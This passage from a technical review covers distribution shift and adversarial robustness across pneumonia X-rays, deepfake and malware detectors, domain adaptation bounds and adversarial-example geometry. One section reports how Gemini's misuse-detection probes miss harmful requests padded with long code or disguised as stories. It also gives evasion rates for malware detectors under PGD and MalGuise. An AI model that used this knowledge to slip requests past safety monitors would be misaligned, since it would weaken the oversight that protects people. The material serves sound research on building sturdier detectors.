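Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. A network could identify the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai in New York. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the NIH.

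The hospital alone was a strong predictor of pneumonia. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. Ranking the images only by hospital, with Mount Sinai above the NIH, gave an AUC of 0.861. The table gives the AUC of a network trained on images from both hospitals.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
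| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana University, not used in training | 0.815 |

The network's score in Indiana was no lower than its score within either of the hospitals it had trained on. It was lower than the 0.931 from the combined test, but that figure was inflated because the network could raise it by telling the two hospitals apart. The Indiana score is uncertain, since only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

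Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, each with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both systems had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the combined test. When one system had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the combined score rose but the Indiana score did not. Only the link between hospital and disease had changed, so this is much stronger evidence than the original comparison.

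### Deepfake detectors outside the laboratory

Deepfake detectors depend heavily on the choice of training data, because researchers usually make the fakes themselves with a few known programs. The suspicious images that Chandra and colleagues used to retrain detectors are part of a 2024 collection of 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites. The researchers first tested three published detectors for each medium, then retrained them on 60% of the material and tested them on the rest. The table shows the averages of the AUCs they published.

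| Medium | Detectors' original tests | Material from 2024 | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The headline drops in AUC are 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, though the published scores for video give a drop of about 41%. These percentages understate the failure because guessing achieves an AUC of 0.5, so a 50% drop from a perfect score leaves no ability to detect fakes.

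Some errors matched visible gaps in the training data. Two video detectors were 21.3% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, and retraining on material that included such videos reduced the difference to 5.4%. Even after retraining, audio detectors did much worse when music played in the background.

The best commercial detectors were 78% accurate on video and 89% accurate on audio, only three points above the best retrained public detectors. This small gap suggests that the commercial detectors' advantage came mostly from better training data. The audio results may be too high, because Chandra and colleagues used commercial detectors to help label some unclear recordings.

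Two other studies found the same weakness. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, made more than 500,000 new face swaps and tested six detectors on them. Fewer than half had an AUC above 0.6. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on political images and videos from social media. The best academic and government detectors reached AUCs of about 0.75 on images and 0.74 on videos.

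Lin and colleagues also compared the images' frequency patterns and found that the genuine images differed from those in laboratory collections as much as the fakes did. The genuine images in laboratory collections are often sharp celebrity portraits, whereas social media sites shrink and compress uploaded images. Torralba and Efros's warning about negative examples applies here, because a detector trained without ordinary compressed photographs learns a poor model of what genuine images look like.

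### Whether wider data solved the problem

Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025) argue in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* that collecting more varied examples cannot remedy training-data bias in these detectors. Recordings differ by device, room, compression method, language, speaking style and the program that made the fake. With ten possibilities for each factor, there are a million combinations, and an eleventh compression method adds another 100,000. Collectors add recordings one at a time, so the uncovered share keeps growing. Berisha and colleagues reanalysed tests of a strong detector and found that its errors rose sharply on speech from programs released in 2024, most of all in meetings, interviews and social media clips.

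The counting argument assumes that a detector needs examples of every combination. A detector that had learned a cue common to many combinations would need far fewer examples. Berisha and colleagues doubt that fake speech has such a cue, because each new program removes traces that older ones left. Their data are consistent with this, but they did not test a detector trained on much broader data.

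Zhou, He and colleagues tested broader training for images in *Simplicity Prevails* (February 2026). They took large vision networks that other groups had pretrained on web images, left them unchanged, and trained one linear layer on top of each. The fakes in the labelled examples came from only one image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, so any breadth had to come from the pretraining. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on four collections of images from social media and internet forums.

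| Newer network | Accuracy | Its predecessor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 94.0 | DINOv2 | 63.6 |
| Perception Encoder | 89.9 | not applicable | |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 84.2 | MetaCLIP | 65.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | 82.2 | SigLIP | 61.0 |

The widely quoted 94% comes from one network, but all four newer networks far outperformed the older ones. The best specialized detector reached 85.0%, and most of the others scored between 52% and 64%. This improvement on the earlier failures is larger than the gain from retuning a simple image detector on the material from 2024.

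Zhou and colleagues attribute newer networks' ability to detect fakes to pretraining data that includes the AI-generated pictures that have spread across the web since 2023. As evidence, they compared two versions of DINOv3 with the same architecture. The version pretrained on web images detected 89.5% of the fakes in one collection, while the version pretrained on satellite images detected 12.1%. But satellite images also lack faces, rooms and nearly everything else in the test photographs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of exposure to fakes from the effect of exposure to ordinary pictures.

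SigLIP 2 fits their explanation poorly. According to Zhou and colleagues, its pretraining images date from 2022, before most of the AI-generated pictures appeared, yet it scored 21 points higher than its predecessor. Better pretraining in general must account for some of the progress.

The remaining failures suggest that the problem has partly shifted to other kinds of images. The DINOv3 detector caught 93% of fakes, but only 65% once they had been photographed from a screen or a print. The four newer networks each caught between 45% and 62% of pictures in which AI had altered only one region. They also missed nearly all genuine photographs that a generator's image encoder had compressed and reconstructed, although it is debatable whether such pictures should count as fake. A specialized detector trained on reconstructed images caught 68% to more than 99% of these. Like the broad networks,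 it succeeded on the kinds of images its training data covered.

Training on narrow data can also undo the benefit of broad data. Zhou and colleagues used the same Stable Diffusion examples to adjust the Perception Encoder itself, through a small set of added parameters. Accuracy on one of the social collections fell from 95.9% to as low as 63.5%, because the added parameters let the network fit the peculiarities of a single generator.

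For fully generated images, wider data solved much of the problem, at least for the generators and websites in these tests. Detectors now depend on what a few organizations gathered from the web and when, and nobody chose that data with deepfakes in mind. This also complicates leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, because engineers must know that the held-out data played no part in training. They can rarely be sure when pretraining used more than a billion images from the public web. For one analysis, Zhou and colleagues had to gather 3,000 new images in late 2025, after the networks' release, to rule out an overlap.

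## What happens when deployment data differ from training data

A training set that represented its task well when engineers collected it can stop doing so once the classifier is in use. What engineers can do about this depends on which part of the distribution has changed. The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y factors in two ways,

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y),

and each of the three standard kinds of shift changes one factor while leaving its partner alone.

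| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each kind of input is | How likely each label is for a given input | More program files arrive packed |
| Label shift | How common each class is | What each class looks like | Malware falls from half of all files to 1% |
| Concept shift | How likely each label is for a given input | How common each kind of input is | A permission that mostly malware requested becomes normal in banking apps |

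The packing example comes from *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025). Packing compresses or encrypts a program file, which changes the features a classifier reads from it but not whether the program is malicious. Real changes usually mix all three kinds. Malware researchers tend to call any such change over time "concept drift" or "drift".

### When only the class proportions change

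Suppose a detector catches 99% of malware and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless files. Its precision is the share of flagged files that really are malware. If π is the share of malware among all files, t the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

The table applies this to 100,000 files.

| Share of malware | Malware flagged | Harmless files flagged | Precision |
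|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 10% | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |
| 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |

The detector and its 99% accuracy are the same in every row. If an analyst tested it on a balanced collection and then installed it where 1% of files are malicious, half of its alarms would be false.

Label shift is simple to correct if engineers know the new proportions. They multiply the classifier's odds of malware by the ratio of the new overall odds of malware to the old. A file with odds of 99 to 1 on balanced data has odds of 99 × 1/99, or 1 to 1, where 1% of files are malicious. But the true proportion is often uncertain. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) lists estimates of the share of malware among Android apps that range from 6% to 18.8%. Over that range, the precision of the detector above would vary from 86% to 96%.

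### Weighting the training examples

Under covariate shift, engineers can in principle train for the new distribution using the old examples. Let S be the source distribution, which produced the training data, and T the target distribution, which the classifier meets in use. Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by

w(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x).

The average weighted loss over the source then equals the average loss over the target, because P_S(x)·w(x) = P_T(x) for every input the source can produce.

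The method becomes unreliable when the two distributions barely overlap. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 training files are packed, but half the files in use are. Each packed file gets a weight of 500 and each of the others a weight of about 0.5. The weighted average is still correct in expectation, but 10 files carry half the total weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is about 40, so the estimate of the target loss is roughly as precise as one based on 40 files drawn from the target distribution.

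If the training set contains no packed files, P_S(x) is zero for them and their weight is undefined, as with the missing red cubes in the toy-block example. Weighting also does little for examples that a large network has memorized, because their loss is near zero and multiplying it by 500 barely changes it. Group DRO has the same problem with small groups.

Adding the missing kinds of examples to the training data, the obvious remedy, can make a classifier worse on other data. *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026) describes Windows malware detectors that did badly on a collection of heavily disguised files. Adding that collection to the training data made the detectors worse on another large collection, SOREL-20M.

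### What the Ben-David bound leaves unknown

In 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues published the best-known guarantee for a classifier that moves from one distribution to another. For any classifier h in a set of candidates H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d(S, T) + λ.

The left side is the target error, which engineers want to know. On the right, ε_S(h) is the source error, which an ordinary held-out test estimates.

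The term d(S, T) measures the difference between the two distributions by comparing how often pairs of candidates disagree on each. For any pair, there is a gap between the disagreement rate on source inputs and the rate on target inputs, and half of d is the largest such gap over all pairs. Measuring d requires no labels, and engineers can approximate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs.

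The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single candidate achieves on both distributions:

λ = min over h′ in H of [ ε_S(h′) + ε_T(h′) ].

If λ is small, some candidate classifier has low error on both the source and target distributions. But calculating λ requires labeled target data, and engineers with enough of it could measure ε_T(h) directly.

Suppose the inputs stay the same but every label reverses. A classifier that made no errors on the source has ε_S(h) = 0, and d is also 0, yet all its predictions on the target are wrong. The bound still holds because any candidate's errors on the source and target must add up to 1, which makes λ equal to 1. An engineer who can measure only the first two terms cannot distinguish this case from one in which nothing has changed.

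The bound has still inspired many training methods, which try to shrink d by learning an internal representation in which source and target inputs look alike. Doing so can increase λ. Suppose half the source files and 10% of the target files are malicious, and the representation makes the two sets indistinguishable. Any classifier that uses it flags the same share q of files in both. Its error is at least |q − 0.5| on the source and at least |q − 0.1| on the target, so the two errors add up to at least 0.4. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) also reports that matching the inputs often aligns misleading attributes such as background or colour. Some of the methods tested there did worse than ordinary training.

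### Malware and the direction of time

Malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split puts some members of nearly every family in the training set and others in the test set, so a classifier can score well by recognizing relatives of its training examples. After deployment, it has to classify programs from families that did not exist at training time. A random split therefore leaks information from the future into training.

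Pendlebury and colleagues measured the leak with 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the work in the extended version of *TESSERACT* with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. DREBIN is a linear classifier that uses features such as the permissions an app requests, and DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses the same features. MaMaDroid models which functions in an app call which others. The table gives F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Recall is the share of malware that the detector catches.

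| How the researchers split the apps | DREBIN, 2014–16 | MaMaDroid, 2014–16 | DREBIN, 2014–18 | DeepDrebin, 2014–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Some test apps older than training apps | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Malware and benign apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Training on 2014, testing on later years | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

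Only the last row resembles real use. The researchers derived three rules for a fair test from these results. Every training app must be older than every test app, the malware and benign apps in each test period must come from the same time, and the share of malware in the test must match the share found in real use.

Both papers warn that breaking the second rule inflates scores, because a classifier can separate old apps from new ones by the system functions they use. Scores were inflated in the three-year data, but in the five-year data DREBIN scored lower with mismatched periods than in the realistic test. A score from mismatched periods is therefore meaningless, and it can be too high or too low. The third rule guards against label shift. A version of DREBIN trained mostly on malware had an F1 of 0.39 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.80 when 90% were. Kan and colleagues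 also found that drift was milder for Windows programs and PDF files than for Android apps.

Even when an evaluation follows these rules, a detector's score can depend on the dataset. *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia et al., 2025) tested five detectors on two Android collections that follow all three rules and cover the same years. All five consistently scored higher on one collection than on the other. The collection with the higher scores counted an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus programs flagged it, whereas the other required four, so the malware in the first may have been easier to recognize. The first collection also took its benign apps from Google Play and its malware from a separate archive, which could let a detector learn where an app came from instead of whether it is malicious.

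The way apps are dated also affects how much detectors appear to deteriorate. Researchers had often used a timestamp inside the file, which can be much earlier than the app's release. When Chow and colleagues instead used the date on which a crawler had found each app, all five detectors deteriorated more during 2017 and early 2018, a period when their performance had looked stable with the file timestamps. Results also changed with the year used for training, so one detector can look better than another because the chosen year happens to favor it.

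### A decade of apps

Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, assembled 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They trained six kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and tested them on later ones. They also tried two methods of keeping a detector current, each with up to 400 newly labelled apps a month: a continuous-learning method from Yizheng Chen and colleagues (2023), and CADE, which looks for apps unlike the training data. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for detectors using features read from an app's files without running it.

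| Method | 2014 | 2016–17 | 2018–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six detectors, no updates | 89–92 | 39–44 | 28–36 |
| Continuous learning | 96 | 87 | 71 |
| CADE | 92 | 52 | 21 |

Most of the loss occurred within three or four years. Scores for detectors that were not updated vary widely from year to year, with standard deviations of 17 to 32 points in the later periods. Despite the drop in F1, the detectors still ranked a random malicious app above a random benign one 80% to 85% of the time on apps from 2018 to 2025. Some of the decline may therefore come from a decision threshold that no longer suits the data, which would be easier to fix than the whole detector.

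Combining file features with recordings of an app's behaviour and maps of its function calls helped in several cases, raising one detector's F1 on the latest apps from 36 to 48. But detectors trained separately on the three kinds of evidence agreed less over time, and by 2024 they agreed less often than chance would predict.

Kamol and colleagues also measured how much the features had changed since 2013 and found that benign apps had changed more than malware, especially in their function calls. Yet Chow and colleagues cite earlier work in which benign apps contributed very little to the decline in performance. The distance between two distributions is thus a poor predictor of how much performance will decline, as the Ben-David bound would suggest, because much of the change may be in features that do not affect the label.

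Regular labelling is the most dependable remedy in these results, but labels are scarce. *DRMD* (2025) quotes older estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's store and that an average company can review about 80 by hand. Some researchers therefore try to retrain only when necessary. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared three statistical methods for detecting changes in the inputs. Retraining when a method flagged a change was nearly as accurate as retraining on a fixed schedule and required fewer new models.

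Such methods do not need immediate labels, which helps because true labels often arrive late, but this also means they cannot detect a pure concept shift, in which the inputs look the same as before. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) compared the rules that decision trees learned in successive periods and found that no single method was best for all the malware families studied. Attackers may also evade or poison the drift detector itself. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) investigates these attacks, which a later section discusses.

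Another approach avoids task-specific training. *Moirae* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that examine an app's behaviour. On apps from 2017 to 2021, the agents' accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92%, while the accuracy of a detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92% to 62%. The agents still missed about 23% of the malware from 2021. The comparison may also break the rule that training data must predate test data, because the general models behind a 2026 system probably learned from text written after these apps appeared.

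### Adapting to drift does not stop an attacker

A detector that keeps up with ordinary changes in malware may still fail against a file designed to evade it. In April 2026, Li, Akil and Bertino tested this in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* with AdvDA, a detector for Windows malware. AdvDA converts each file to an image and trains a ResNet-18 to have low error on old files, to have low error on a few labelled new ones, and to represent old and new files so that they are hard to tell apart. The last goal is meant to shrink d in the Ben-David bound.

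The old files dated from March to May 2024. Each month from July to November, the researchers retrained the detector with 500 labelled new files and tested it on the following month's malware. Each month, between 27% and 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before.

They used two attacks. PGD had full access to the model and changed every pixel of the image slightly. MalGuise had access only to the detector's score and rewrote the program's instructions without changing what the program does. The researchers then trained defended versions of the detector on attacked files, either from the new period only or from both periods. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the percentage of unaltered malware detected. The PGD columns and rows use a limit of 2/255 or 8/255 on the change to each pixel.

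| Training | PGD at 8/255 succeeds | MalGuise succeeds | Unaltered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDA alone | 100 | 13 | 70 |
| PGD at 2/255, both periods | 76 | 14 | 67 |
| PGD at 8/255, both periods | 12 | 10 | 58 |
| MalGuise, new period only | 100 | 5 | 70 |
| MalGuise, both periods | 100 | 3 | 31 |

Adapting the detector to drift did not by itself make it robust. Robustness to one attack, PGD or MalGuise, did not carry over to the other, and training against weak PGD gave little protection against strong PGD. Defending against PGD required attacking the old files as well. For MalGuise, attacking them added little protection, more than halved the detection rate and made training take about 77 times as long as with AdvDA alone.

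MalGuise is the more realistic of the two attacks because it produces working programs. PGD changes the image, and it may be impossible to build a working program that produces the altered image, so its 100% is a worst case. MalGuise's 13% may be too low for malware in general, because the researchers attacked only files that all nine versions of the detector had caught, and these were probably the easiest to recognize.

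### From short prompts to long ones

Distribution shift can be as simple as a change in input length. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes how Google DeepMind detects requests for help with cyberattacks. It uses probes, small classifiers that work from a language model's internal numbers, as Fomin's prompt classifiers did. A probe takes little extra computation because the model has already computed those numbers. The researchers trained most of their probes on prompts of ordinary length and tested them on prompts padded with computer code, many of them close to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

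One standard design, the attention probe, gives each token a score and takes a weighted average, with more weight on tokens that look relevant. It missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of long ones. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. If one token has relevance s and the other n − 1 have relevance 0, its weight in the average is

e^s / (e^s + n − 1).

With s = 8, that weight is 0.75 among 1,000 tokens but 0.003 among a million. The padding drowns out the request.

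Taking the highest score instead of an average avoids this dilution but causes false alarms, because at least one of a million harmless tokens is likely to score high by chance. Kramár and colleagues compromised by averaging scores over a sliding window of 10 tokens and taking the highest average. They also used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves programs, to search for other designs. The table gives error rates in percent. The disguised attacks are short attacks that a language model rewrote as stories.

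| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 10 | 88 | 0 | 43 |
| Same probe, highest score instead of average | 8 | 0 | 44 | 4 |
| Sliding window | 9 | 3 | 1.2 | 42 |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 10 | 5 | 1.7 | 28 |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 9 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 36 |
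| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 9 | 6 | 0.7 | 21 |

Training on long prompts worked well but cost 22 times as much. The sliding window achieved most of the same gain without any long training examples. Representational bias had caused the failure, and the window replaced it with a better-suited bias, the assumption that a harmful request occupies a short stretch of text.

Sending uncertain cases to a full language model also helped. When the probe passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower measured error than either alone, though the error bars overlap. Google DeepMind has since deployed probes of this type with Gemini, but they remain vulnerable to deliberate disguise. The one design in the table that caught nearly all disguised attacks also raised false alarms on 44% of long harmless prompts.

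### Whether familiar accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

Engineers often choose the classifier that scores best on held-out data and hope it will also be best on data that differ from the training data. This works for many shifts, including the one to Benjamin Recht's new test photographs. In 2021, John Miller and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship between accuracy on held-out data and accuracy on shifted data across many models and datasets, which they called "accuracy on the line".

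A small calculation shows when to expect it. Suppose a sound cue gives the right label with probability c everywhere, while a shortcut does so with probability p in the training data and 1 − p in use. A classifier that follows the shortcut on a share s of inputs and the sound cue on the rest has

familiar accuracy = s·p + (1 − s)·c

accuracy in use = s·(1 − p) + (1 − s)·c.

Suppose c is 85%. If p is 75%, relying more on the shortcut lowers accuracy both on familiar data and in use, so the classifier that does better on familiar data also does better in use. If p is 98%, relying more on the shortcut raises accuracy on familiar data but lowers it in use, so choosing the classifier with the highest held-out score selects the one that is least accurate in use.

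*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) demonstrates this with artificial data in which shape is the valid cue and colour the shortcut. As colour became more reliable in training, an ordinary classifier's accuracy on the training data rose towards 99%, while its accuracy after the reversal fell to 14%. A classifier restricted to shape stayed near 85% both in training and after the reversal. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports a milder effect in photographs. Strengthening the link between colour and vehicle type raised accuracy on trucks by 4.2% but lowered the detection score for trucks on unbiased images by 21%.

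The relationship can also break down during a single training run. In *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, Monin (2026) trained small networks to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a coloured pixel that revealed the correct class. In many runs, accuracy with and without the pixel rose together for a long time before a lasting gap opened. In other runs, which differed only in the random seed, no gap appeared. The underspecified training described earlier depended on the seed in a similar way.

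Monin then tried to predict the gap using only signals from training, such as the network's confidence over the last 100 steps. A simple classifier predicted whether a gap would open within 200 steps with 74% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 58% on a different architecture. The method is promising as an early warning, but Monin developed it with a known shortcut and left out runs in which the gap opened too soon.

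High accuracy also does not ensure that a classifier can recognize inputs unlike its training data. According to *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), this ability improved with ordinary accuracy up to about 76%, the level of a standard ResNet-50, and then declined slightly, though both trends were weak.

### Whether domain-generalization methods beat ordinary training

Domain generalization uses training data from several sources, or domains, to find a rule that will work in a new one. Invariant risk minimization, a well-known example from 2019, penalizes a network if the best final layer for its internal representation differs between domains. This penalty should reduce the network's reliance on cues that are reliable in one domain but misleading in another.

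Researchers have struggled to confirm that methods designed to handle differences between training and deployment data work better than ordinary training. In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared many of these methods on several image collections and found that none clearly beat carefully tuned ordinary training. Fomin's attempts to repair prompt classifiers were similarly disappointing.

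How well a classifier copes with this mismatch depends on the task. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compares training methods on images of coloured digits, where colour is a simple misleading cue that varies strongly between domains. With 500 training examples, invariant risk minimization reached 72% accuracy on the shifted test and ordinary training reached 69%. With 2,000 examples, they reached 91% and 90%. Quadrupling the data added about 20 points, far more than switching to invariant risk minimization, whose advantage was about as large as the variation between random seeds. Training on grey images, which requires knowing that colour is the problem, gave 82% with 500 examples and 93% with 2,000.

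Engineers can achieve much larger gains when they also have unlabelled examples from the target, a setting called domain adaptation. The method in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* improved on ordinary training by 39 points on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA, but by only 7 on coloured digits. These tasks were chosen because a misleading cue dominates them, so the results are little evidence of how the method handles subtler shifts. If a cue predicts the label equally well in every training domain, comparing those domains cannot show that it will fail in the next one.

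## When an attacker chooses the inputs

Most of the shifts in the previous section would have happened whatever classifier was in use. In an evasion attack, the shift depends on the classifier, because the attacker chooses each input to make that classifier fail. Evasion is therefore the worst distribution shift within the attacker's reach. Its risk has nearly the same form as ordinary risk:

average risk = E[ L(f(x), y) ]

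worst-case risk = E[ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ].

L is the loss, the expectation is over the original distribution, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. For CIFAR-10, S usually contains every change of at most 8/255 to each pixel value, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. With 0/1 loss, the worst-case risk is one minus the robust accuracy that a perfect attack would measure.

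Training usually lowers the average risk, and the worst-case risk can rise at the same time. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, showed this with points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. One of their networks could form only ellipsoidal boundaries,

α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where the z's are the input's coordinates after a rotation. Such a network makes no errors if every α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. The researchers started one training run from a perfect setting. The average loss kept falling, but the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples.

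Another run, with a million training points and an ordinary initialization, ended with 325 of the 500 coefficients outside the correct range, yet its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. A random point has small coordinates in all 500 directions, so the errors from coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can avoid this cancellation by pushing a point along a few directions with bad coefficients.

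### Errors in noise and errors nearby

Image classifiers also make mistakes on pictures with added random noise. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that these mistakes and adversarial examples have the same source.

The argument is exact for a linear classifier, which has a flat boundary. Suppose that every pixel value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can change the label, and that part also has standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. If a share μ of the noisy copies cross the boundary, its distance from the clean image is

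d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With an error rate of 1% and σ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33 and the boundary is 0.23 away. The noise as a whole has a typical length of σ√n for an image with n pixel values.

| Pixel values in the image | Typical length of the noise | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 5.5 | 0.23 |
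| 150,528 (224 by 224 pixels, in colour) | 39 | 0.23 |

On the largest image, an attacker needs a change only 1/167 as long as random noise that causes an error 1% of the time. For the same reason, the averaging classifier on clustered data withstood random noise but not a much shorter attack.

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula described them. For test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most results were close to the linear prediction.

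The formula is less accurate for the nearest error of any kind. Noise with σ = 0.08 caused an ImageNet network to classify a photograph of a panda as "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts a "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack targeting that label found one at 0.189. An attack targeting any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

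The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends part of the argument to every classifier. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes errors on a share μ of an image's noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary reaches this limit, and the five networks that Ford and colleagues measured were already close to it. Making such networks much more robust around noisy images therefore requires reducing their errors in noise. The theorem doesn't cover the clean image at the centre, which could be further from any error.

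Because of this link, engineers can also check a proposed defence with little computation, by measuring whether it reduces errors in noise. Some defences only make gradients useless to the attacker, without moving the boundary. Ford and colleagues found that these defences did not reduce errors in noise, whereas adversarial training did.

### Why random tests miss adversarial examples

Even if noise and attacks lead to the same errors, testers could find adversarial examples by adding noise only if the noise were much longer than the attack. When the two have the same length, a flat boundary that the attack just reaches is √n standard deviations of the noise away, where n is the number of input values. That distance is 55 standard deviations for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an image with 150,528 values, so the noise would practically never cross the boundary.

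Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved a bound that covers longer noise too. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance ε, and a tester draws random changes uniformly from a ball of radius r, the probability that one of them flips the label is at most

½(1 − ε²/r²)^(n/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image and a ball five times as wide as the distance to the boundary, this is less than 1 in 10²⁷.

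They then tested real networks trained to distinguish between pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. These classifiers were typically about 96% accurate, but a simple gradient attack could fool them on about 90% of test images. For each vulnerable image, the researchers drew 2,000 random changes at several sizes. The table gives the share of vulnerable images for which at least one random change fooled the classifier.

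| Largest random change, relative to the attack | Images with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 2.6% |
| 10 times | 41% |

On ImageNet, the attack could fool a ResNet-50 on 94% of images. Random changes up to ten times as large as the attack's changes fooled the network on only 2.5% of those images.

At the smaller sizes, successes on CIFAR-10 are rare but still far more common than the bound for a flat boundary allows. Either the boundaries curve towards the images in some places, or the simple attack often missed the nearest error and overestimated ε. Either way, a tester who tried 2,000 moderate random changes would usually conclude that a vulnerable classifier was stable.

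It is less clear that training on noisy images helps. Sutton and colleagues found that it greatly reduced accuracy and barely reduced the share of images open to attack. Ford and colleagues found that it increased the average distance from an image to the nearest error. Both results can be true, because a boundary can move further from an image and still be close enough for an attacker to reach.

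### Whether adversarial examples are inevitable

Several theorems from 2018 seem to show that every classifier has adversarial examples. They make different assumptions, and researchers disagree about whether real images satisfy them.

Gilmer and colleagues showed that if a classifier mislabels a share μ of the points on their inner sphere, the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most about −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. In 500 dimensions, this limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and about 0.23 for an error rate of 1 in 10 million. Reducing errors by a factor of 100,000 thus little more than doubles the possible robustness.

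An ordinary ReLU network came close to this limit. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones, but an attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. The theorem does not apply to a classifier without errors. The network with the ellipsoidal boundary reached such a perfect solution, with no adversarial examples, when it was trained on an unlimited supply of new points.

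Ali Shafahi and colleagues removed the assumption of errors. In the form given by *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, their theorem concerns inputs whose n values all lie between 0 and 1, and a class to which the classifier assigns less than half of this space. The share of the class's inputs that the classifier either mislabels or would relabel after some change of length at most ε is at least

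1 − U·e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the class's highest probability density. If the class is spread evenly over the whole space, U is 1, and a change of length 1 is enough for 99% of inputs. In an image with 150,528 values, that is a typical change of 0.0026 per value, less than one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for images that a smooth generator makes from Gaussian random numbers.

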